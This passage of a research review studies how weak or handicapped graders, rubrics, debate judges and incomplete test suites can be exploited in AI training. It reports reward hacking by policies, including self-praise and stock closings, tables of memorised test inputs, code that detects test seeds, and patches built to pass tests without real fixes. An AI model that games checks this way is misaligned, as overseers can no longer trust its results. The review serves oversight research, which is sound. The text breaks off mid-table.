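The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long. They made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. The rubrics did little to discourage this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% went to criteria about errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly presents two cases in which a poor answer gets full marks on a model-written rubric.

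The instructions for the comparison without rubrics may have widened the gap, because they required judges to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the habit the policy had learned. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

The strong grader reduced the harm. With GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the overall rating in medicine fell by 0.95 under the strong grader and by 2.26 under the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 under the strong grader and by 1.65 under the weak one. No grader could have removed the harm entirely by applying these rubrics more accurately, because the fault was in the rubrics' criteria.

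This failure is closer to the problem of judging superhuman work than a misread criterion is, because people can't list the faults to look for in work they don't understand. But the panel detected the decline once it stopped using the rubrics, so the rubrics had omitted something that current models could judge.

### Biases added on purpose

Mahmoud and colleagues could sort GPT-4o-mini's errors only after training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, chose the errors beforehand. Their testbed, CHERRL, uses one judge to score an answer against the rubric and another to look for a chosen feature. The reward is

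reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The first judge isn't given the bonus, so its score shows whether the answers are really improving. That score is still a model's estimate, whereas an exact true score is available when the flaw is programmed into an arithmetic checker. In a small check, the first judge's scores differed from the researchers' by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

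They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with one of four biases in each run. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. They dated its onset to the step at which the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring answers.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
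|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Closing such as "feel free to ask" | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The VerInstruct runs used IFBench, another test of instruction following, where training without a bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3. Every biased run did worse than the corresponding run without a bonus, and all the biased VerInstruct runs ended below the untrained model.

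The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 0.58. In that case, training on the rubric score discourages self-praise at first, which may be why the policy took so long to exploit it. This pattern is only suggestive because there were just six runs. Exploitation also began earlier when the bonus was larger. For "feel free", it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

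The self-praise runs took the longest to go wrong and then did the most damage, although the judge applying the rubric was as skilled as in the unbiased runs. One exploitable preference was enough to cause the failure, as it was with grader S and its double-checking line.

These biases were also fairly easy to detect. Wang and colleagues built an agent that read the answers, the rubrics and the combined scores but had no information about the bonus. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini's undeserved credits have no recurring phrase to search for, and Mahmoud and colleagues found them by having three stronger models check every criterion.

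## Judges that cannot see the source text

GPT-4o-mini could see each medical answer but still misread many of them. An older way to weaken a judge is to hide material it needs without reducing its abilities, as Irving and colleagues did with their image classifier. Later researchers used stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the judge could not see.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues describe two early experiments in which one- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues later found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 debated instead.

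### A story that only the debaters can read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got the design to work with language models as debaters. Their questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and concerned science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Every reader with unlimited time had answered these questions correctly, but fewer than half of those given only 45 seconds with the story had. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

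Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. For each argument, a debater wrote 16 drafts, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, and was told to trust only verified quotations.

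| What the judge had | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | Not tested |

When the judge was a language model, debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy further, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. Researchers still use this design, for instance in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025).

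### Quotations did most of the work

Khan and colleagues also showed the judge only the quotations, or only the arguments. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The free text of the arguments apparently helped the debater who was defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues point out that if the judge had no way to check quotations, that debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

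The human judges' mistakes fit this picture, since the judges mostly lacked evidence and seldom reasoned badly from the evidence they had. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and the researchers read all of these cases. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed a key piece of evidence, and in only 2%, the judge had drawn an invalid conclusion. (One mistake could have several causes.) In consultancy, judges usually went wrong because they couldn't get a consultant with the wrong answer to reveal the passage that disproved it.

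Kenton, Siegel and colleagues have two further doubts about QuALITY. Extra rounds of debate didn't improve accuracy on it, so exposing flaws in an opponent's case, the supposed strength of debate, may hardly matter there. They also think it may be unrealistic to assume that overseers of superhuman systems will have a reliable quotation checker.

### Less capable judges that see everything

Khan and colleagues had first tried debate without hiding anything from the judge. When Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on exam questions, it did no better than when it answered the questions alone. Debaters who had to defend a wrong answer also often conceded. The researchers recommended QuALITY to others partly because debate worked on it, so debate's success on QuALITY is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

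Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared the two designs on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

When judges could not see the article, debate made all of them except Gemma 7B more accurate than they were without help. Judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves. The benefit of debate mostly disappeared on tasks where nothing was hidden. On the text-only tasks of this kind, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

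The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this. The judge had access to all the information the debaters had, and it was the same model as they were.

Debate did have one advantage that would matter in training. When a consultant chose which answer to defend, judges found it about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When a second debater argued against that answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

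### Checking a quotation and checking a proof

For example, a judge who hasn't read a story can't say whether its captain knew before launch that the ship's hull was cracked. If one debater quotes a sentence in which the captain reads the engineer's report on the crack, and the program confirms that the sentence is in the story, the judge then knows nearly as much about this question as someone who has read the whole story.

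Suppose a judge can see a whole proof but doesn't know what convergence is. The proof contains the step "this sequence is bounded, so it converges", which one debater calls invalid and the other calls a standard theorem. More rounds of argument would only give the judge more text it can't assess, and it might side with whichever debater sounded more certain.

Hiding the source text from a judge simulates a lack of evidence, not a lack of understanding. The judge really doesn't know what the text says, which makes this design better than using a grader with a single exploitable quirk. But one verified sentence can give the judge the information it lacks, while an overseer who can't follow a superhuman proof has the same problem even with the full proof available. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' objection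 to relying on hidden text alone.

A counterexample can help a judge who lacks skill much as a quotation helps a judge who cannot see the source text. Suppose a step in a proof assumes that every bounded sequence converges. A debater could offer the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which stays between 0 and 1 but never settles on one value. A judge who has just learned what "bounded" and "converges" mean can check this in seconds, even if it would never have thought of the example. How much debate can help an unskilled judge depends on how often debaters can find counterexamples this easy to check, and on whether the judge checks them.

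### When a critic helps a judge who sees the whole problem

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate and consultancy on 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires a solver to infer a rule from example grids of coloured squares and apply it to a new grid. In debate, a strong model proposes an answer, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. A weaker judge, who sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, then labels the answer correct or incorrect. Hidden tests and exact solutions show which labels were right.

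Their measure is macro-F1. For each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the label "correct", precision is the share of answers with that label that are actually correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that get the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Like MCC, macro-F1 is low for a judge that accepts everything. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, that judge's macro-F1 is (0.82 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.41.

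| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | How often the judge checked, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5 35B (65.2%) | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
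| Code | gpt-oss-120b (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20b (59.0%) | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B (65.2%) | Qwen3 4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs, with gains of roughly 7 to 16 points. The low end comes from the larger Qwen pair, which gained only 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairs, debate lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often it rejected correct answers.

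Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only under two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer. In the two critic-judge pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better. Second, the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In samples of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20b had worked through the problem itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates.

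Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In the pairs where debate helped, the judge's score with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. The judges used nearly everything the critic knew but didn't go much beyond it.

Gemini 3 Flash is the most encouraging case because it could solve so few of the puzzles. But finding the rule behind a puzzle is much harder than comparing grids once a critic has pointed to a mismatch. In the programming tasks, a critic could name an input on which the program fails. When a program can check the answers to a task, a critic can probably demonstrate many flaws in them this briefly. A judge may therefore be poor at solving such a task and still follow the decisive objection, unlike someone judging work they don't understand.

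The size of the benefit also depends on how much the experimenter weakens the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model on the same programming debates, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score under debate barely moved (0.833 to 0.837), but the score under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, because the stronger judge could find more of the errors without a critic. A critic helps a weaker judge more, as long as the judge can still check what the critic says.

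### Work that is too long to read

A defender of hidden-text experiments can reply that some superhuman work will be hard to oversee because there is too much of it to read. Thousands of AI agents might produce a year of records in which any single page is easy to understand. An overseer who can't read them all is much like a judge who can't see the story, and both could check any passage that someone pointed out.

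In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, the same instructions with and without the source. They tested the judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good ones it leaves alone. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so seeing the document made much more difference than the choice of judge. Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, rose from about 0.15 to nearly 0.6.

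In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't give an answer. Without the passages, the judge found no fault with this cautious reply in any of three attempts. When given the passages, it identified one that gave a price per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, or 11% of the text, and it still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. However, it made more false accusations, 3.73 instead of 3.36 per error-free answer, and so missed the target that the researchers had set in advance. For summaries of long documents, supplying the document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. A judge with more text than it can use may therefore do little better than one with no text, which supports the analogy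 with an overseer who has too much to read.

The analogy works less well when the fault doesn't fit into a short passage. Confirming that a year of records contains no unauthorised payment requires going through all of them. A malicious change to a program might be spread over several files that each look harmless. Khan and colleagues found that, even with short stories, the right answer was hard to support with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong. It also matters who picks the passages. Kumar and colleagues selected theirs automatically, whereas an overseer of a superhuman system might have to rely on that system, or on a rival model, to find the right ones.

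Kumar and colleagues also examined what happens when a model revises its work to satisfy a judge that lacks the source. In a test of instruction following, the share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70% after one round of the judge's feedback. When the model was told to revise without feedback, the share rose from 84% to 87%. The judge's handicap was extreme in this test, since it hadn't seen the instructions that the answers were supposed to follow. But answers to factual questions also got worse when the judge had seen the question and lacked only the background text.

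On news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the true ones. A model that follows such a judge will change sentences that were correct, even if it hasn't found a flaw to exploit, so the damage probably has little to do with reward hacking.

### Judges who share the author's context

Hiding the history of how a piece of work was produced can also make a judge better. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote the essay, and they repeated this five times. People with a background in the humanities scored the same essays without seeing the earlier drafts or the feedback.

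With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell towards the end. The model's weights never changed, so this was reward hacking within a single conversation. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the history, gave scores close to the human ones, so using a weak judge can't alone explain the inflated scores.

Pan and colleagues then varied whether each role could see one or three previous rounds. When author and judge saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Each condition had only 23 essays, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected. GPT-4 inflated scores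 less than GPT-3.5 did.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar effect in newer models. They asked models to rate program changes either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just written them. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same reply that it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty code. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently help.

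The effect was much weaker, or absent, when the researchers inserted another model's work into the conversation as if the judge had written it. A developer who tests a judge on a fixed set of other models' outputs could therefore overestimate how well it will grade its own outputs. Khullar and colleagues found that only telling a model that it had written something did not produce the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), such labels did shift the scores that judges gave research proposals, though the direction depended on which quality the judges were rating.

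## Graders without tools or with incomplete tests

Authorship labels and conversation history can shift a judge's scores because the judge can rely only on text. The results of a calculation or a program's tests don't depend on who wrote the answer or how confident they sound. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge with only a prompt must infer whether an answer is right, while a judge with tools can look for evidence outside the answer. Running code and searching were the most common tools among the 34 judges it classified.

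*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. A judge that could run code counted 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, found that the second was not all in capitals, and picked the first. A judge without the tool counted 23 and 20, and picked the second response on the grounds that it contained more.

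Researchers can weaken a grader by forbidding it to calculate or run code, or by removing some of the tests a program must pass. They can also have it check only the outcome, so that a correct final number earns full marks even if the working is wrong. Losing code execution or tests makes a grader less accurate, but the two lead to different mistakes.

### Ten tests and three tests

Suppose a policy has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The grader accepts a program only if it passes every test. Here are ten tests and the outputs of two wrong programs:

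| Years tested | Correct answer | Program that checks only divisibility by 4 | Program that accepts any year but 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | No | No |
| 1600, 1996, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2001 | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 1800, 1900, 2100 | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |

If the researcher keeps only the tests for 2020, 2023 and 2024, both wrong programs get full marks.

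Suppose the policy writes eight programs in a GRPO group. Two are correct, three check only divisibility by 4, and three fail even the easy tests. With ten tests, the divisibility programs get an advantage of −0.58 and become less likely. With only three tests, they get +0.77, the same as the correct programs, so training no longer distinguishes between them.

The three tests accept the divisibility program every time, even if its comments are rewritten. Anyone who knows the leap-year rule can easily find this gap in the tests by running the program on 1900.

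A judge that reads the program without running it has no such fixed gap. It may apply the century rule and reject the program, or accept it because the code is tidy and described in a comment as following the full calendar rules. The policy can therefore change the verdict by changing the comment.

### A calculator for the debaters only

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) put a judge at a disadvantage by giving a calculator to some stronger models but never to the judge. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, assessed 100 grade-school maths problems, each with a right and a wrong answer. The stronger models argued for one of the answers. Two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, took part both with and without a calculator.

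Most debate experiments measure the judge's accuracy. Sudhir and colleagues object that a judge working alone without the missing resource is too weak a baseline. For instance, a judge who hasn't read a story will do better after almost any exchange that reveals some of it. The improvement shows that information reached the judge, which could happen even if the procedure does nothing to discourage lying.

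In an extreme case, the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time when free to choose, so this judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight.

Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood:

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

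Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the corresponding probability for the false answer. The two usually come from separate conversations, so they needn't add to 1. If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is 0.

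The measure also makes the unaided judge a fair baseline. The unaided judge's ASD is the advantage a model gets by telling the judge what the judge already believes, if that belief is true.

For their results, Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a scoring rule that has a maximum of 2 and can't produce infinite values. The unaided judge scored 1.24, the four versions of debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, and consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37. The judge was therefore much easier to mislead when it questioned a single consultant than when it worked alone.

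The experiment shows little about how the lack of a calculator affected the judge. The main results combine models with and without one, and the judge was never given one for comparison. A calculator might not have helped the judge much anyway. When Sudhir and colleagues had a model write the wrong answers, they told it to avoid arithmetic errors, because debaters with calculators would catch them, and to prefer conceptual errors such as confusing "more" with "less". A judge with a calculator could have confirmed every sum in such an answer and still accepted it.

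### Reading a program without running it

Xu and colleagues made the comparison more directly by training judges on identical data with and without code execution. The judges that could run code were more accurate on reasoning and on instructions like the one about the letter O, but slightly worse on ordinary chat and safety.

Giving judges a tool without training them to use it had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 75.0% to 84.0% on checkable instructions when it compared pairs of answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored answers one at a time fell from 57.4% to 34.0% on the same kind of task.

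Surprisingly, code execution didn't help Gemini judge programs. Its accuracy on pairs of short programs was 86.5% without the tool and 85.2% with it. A judge that can run a program still has to choose inputs that would expose errors and know what the output should be, both of which the user's request supplied in the letter O example.

A poor prompt may explain some of the apparent effect of a missing tool. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o compare long factual answers. With a one-line prompt, adding web search raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%. With a detailed prompt that also asked the judge to write its own answer, search raised it only from 78% to 80%.

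Judges that don't run code also seem to rely on what its author says about it. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained a model to read 26 attempts at fixing a bug and pick the best one. The model picked a correct fix for 42.8% of the bugs when it could read the coding agent's thoughts and actions along with its final code, and for 37.6% when it saw only the code. That record of thoughts and actions contains real evidence, such as the results of the agent's tests, so relying on it isn't always a mistake. But an agent being trained with such a judge could learn to write more reassuring comments about its work.

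Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked a judge's verdicts by running the code. A language model wrote extra tests to catch known wrong fixes, and a judge read each test and decided whether it would work. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the new test rejected the correct fix, and in 16 it still accepted the wrong one. In one set of runs, the judge reported that 7 of 8 faulty tasks were repaired, but only 1 was.

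Judges that only read code may be much more accurate when a weak model wrote it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, asked judges to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed a short set of tests, without running the programs. On programs by models with about a billion parameters, GPT-5.6 had an AUC of 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, had AUCs of only 0.62 and 0.64 when each judged its own programs.

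The stronger models' mistakes were apparently harder to see. The two judges were not clearly favouring their own work, because they did about as badly on each other's programs as on their own. With only two models and one set of short tasks, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that testing a code-reading judge on a weak model's errors can greatly overstate how well it will oversee a strong model.

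### How often real tests accept wrong programs

Some testbeds, including one called CATCH that Rajan lists, have opportunities to cheat built in, so their designers know where to look. Ordinary test suites have accidental gaps. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, contains 500 real software problems from GitHub. A fix counts as correct if the program passes the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that a fix can therefore pass even if it breaks something these files don't cover.

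Rajan took 49 of the tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 write fixes meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. To check whether a passing fix differed from the reference fix, Rajan ran both on the same 6 to 12 extra inputs. On 11 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing fix behaved differently. Without this check the figure would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the only intended cheat that passed was the correct solution.

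The result depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found such fixes for 57.8% of the tasks on average. Both attackers saw the beginning of the reference fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found such fixes for 32.0% of the tasks. A fix that differs from the reference may be a legitimate alternative. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the problem description mentions, the rates fell to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

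Wrong fixes also pass the tests when nobody has asked for them. Rajan examined 873 passing solutions from a collection used to train another coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference solution on a case the problem described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. One solution detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table.

Adding tests closes many gaps, but new tests can be wrong too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks and found that for 53 of them, the added tests required a detail of the reference fix that other correct solutions might lack. After the researchers corrected these tests, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed before, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

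### What incomplete tests do to training

Zhang tested whether such gaps harm a policy. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and another project has generated about 105 more for each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 of these problems, grading it with either the original tests or the extra ones. The two versions were otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the criteria for judging it.

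Before training, Zhang also measured how leaky each problem's original tests were. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per problem. Leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

This simple audit predicted where training would reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

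The policy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the one trained on the extra tests, but the two did almost equally well on new problems. There, the policy trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), a difference well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the largest acceptable loss.

The effect was small partly because not all the extra reward went to bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because of invalid inputs, time limits or faults in the extra tests.

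The policy also didn't learn to exploit the gaps. The share of faulty programs among the rewarded ones stayed roughly level during training, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in that share either, though for one of them the test was too weak to rule out growth.

The fixed errors of a test suite did less damage than grader S, although both are systematic. The double-checking line worked on grader S for every question, while forgetting the century rule earns a reward on the leap-year problem but doesn't help on a problem about sorting. A policy needs a trick that works across many problems, such as recognising the tests' inputs, to raise its reward much this way, and Zhang found no sign of one.

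In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on longer tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 real software problems with either the original tests or strengthened ones. The model trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of the problems in a version of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the model trained with the original tests had reached at most 55.5% by step 350. The model with the original tests appeared to master more of its training problems (40.9% against 29.0% by step 250), but some of those successes were evidently false.

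The two results are compatible. The *Arctic-SWE* comparison included only problems whose original tests had accepted a plausible wrong fix, whereas Zhang's audit flagged only 77 of 250. The tasks were also longer, which leaves more room for partial solutions. But most of the *Arctic-SWE* comparisons used a single run per setting, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Work that no available test can settle

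Test suites become less reliable guides as programs grow. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test did both in one query.

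Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it must be ordinary failure. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they could build the separate features but couldn't make them work together.

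The researchers could find even these gaps because they knew what a working database should return and could write the missing tests. An overseer of superhuman work might lack that knowledge. Suppose a model writes a program to predict how a new alloy will corrode over fifty years in seawater. An engineer can run the program but can't test its prediction, because nobody knows what the output should be. The engineer would have to judge the program by reading it and its explanation.

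A judge that is not allowed to run code therefore imitates this overseer more closely than a test suite with tests removed does. The judge and the overseer both have to rely on how the work reads, which a policy can influence without improving the work. The judge is still a poor imitation for short programs, which a capable judge can trace line by line, and for any program where a single run would show whether it works.

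Letting the judge run the program while withholding the expected outputs would come closer still. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in roughly that position when it judged pairs of programs with the code tool, and it did no better than it did without the tool. But those problems were simple enough that it could often have worked out the right outputs itself, which the engineer with the alloy can't do.

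## Graders with programmed flaws and a known true score

An experimenter can choose a task so simple that a short program scores every answer perfectly, unlike a fifty-year corrosion forecast, where nobody can say what the right output is. The experimenter can then make a bad grader by adding a flaw to a copy of the program, and will know which answers it scores too high and which too low.

### A word game with careless graders

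*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guessed.

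A grader can work out this score by finding the bad word closest to the clue and counting the good words that are closer still. The researchers wrote three flawed versions:

- The lazy grader skips two of the six good words, so it sometimes scores too low.
- The negligent grader ignores two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scores too high.
- The biased grader halves the similarity of two of the bad words, so it also tends to score too high.

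Suppose the clue is "ocean". Its similarity to the good words is 0.8 for "wave", 0.7 for "ship", 0.6 for "fish", 0.5 for "salt", 0.3 for "moon" and 0.1 for "chair". For the bad words it is 0.65 for "beach", 0.4 for "storm", 0.2 for "king" and 0.1 for "pen". The program guesses "wave", "ship" and then the bad word "beach", so the true score is 2. A lazy grader that skips "ship" and "moon" gives 1. A negligent grader that ignores "beach" and "pen" treats "storm" as the closest bad word and gives 4. A biased grader that halves the similarity of those two words does the same.

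The researchers also trained policies with an extra incentive to fool the grader. It favoured clues that got a high score from the flawed grader and a low one from a flawless reference grader, and it left the reward unchanged when the two agreed. An ordinary training run may miss a weakness by luck, so a policy that still plays well with this incentive is better evidence that the oversight is robust. They tested the trained policies on 4,096 new games:

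| Grader | Strength of the incentive | True score | Grader's score | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 0 or 0.75 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| Lazy | 0 | 3.06 | 2.40 | 49% |
| Lazy | 0.75 | 2.71 | 2.30 | 66% |
| Negligent | 0 | 2.78 | 4.22 | 43% |
| Negligent | 0.75 | 1.73 | 4.00 | 25% |
| Biased | 0 | 2.69 | 4.26 | 41% |
| Biased | 0.75 | 1.46 | 3.94 | 22% |

Without the incentive, training with the lazy grader lowered the policy's true score by 0.23 points, and the true score was still higher than the score the grader gave. Training with the negligent or biased grader lowered the true score by more than twice as much. Both graders gave scores far above the true score of even the best policy, which hid the loss. A developer who saw only the graders' scores would have picked the policy trained with the biased grader as the best of the four.

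With the incentive, the true score under the negligent grader fell from 2.78 to 1.73, while the grader's own score hardly changed. Even a grader that ignored only one bad word was vulnerable. An incentive half as strong lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the grader's score by about 0.05.

The lazy grader never gives more than the true score, so a policy can't earn undeserved credit from it. With the incentive, the policy stopped using some of the good words the grader had been missing. The grader's accuracy therefore rose from 49% to 66% while the policy got worse.

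### Flaws that a helper can cover

The researchers then let models do part of the grading. In their version of consultancy, the policy lists the good words that its clue targets, and the grader checks only whether the guesser would reach all of them before a bad word. The grader no longer has to search the good words, so laziness stops mattering. In the critique procedure, a second model lists bad words that the guesser would supposedly pick before one of the targets. The grader checks only those words, so negligence stops mattering too.

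These are the true scores with the incentive at 0.75:

| Grader's flaw | Plain scoring | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
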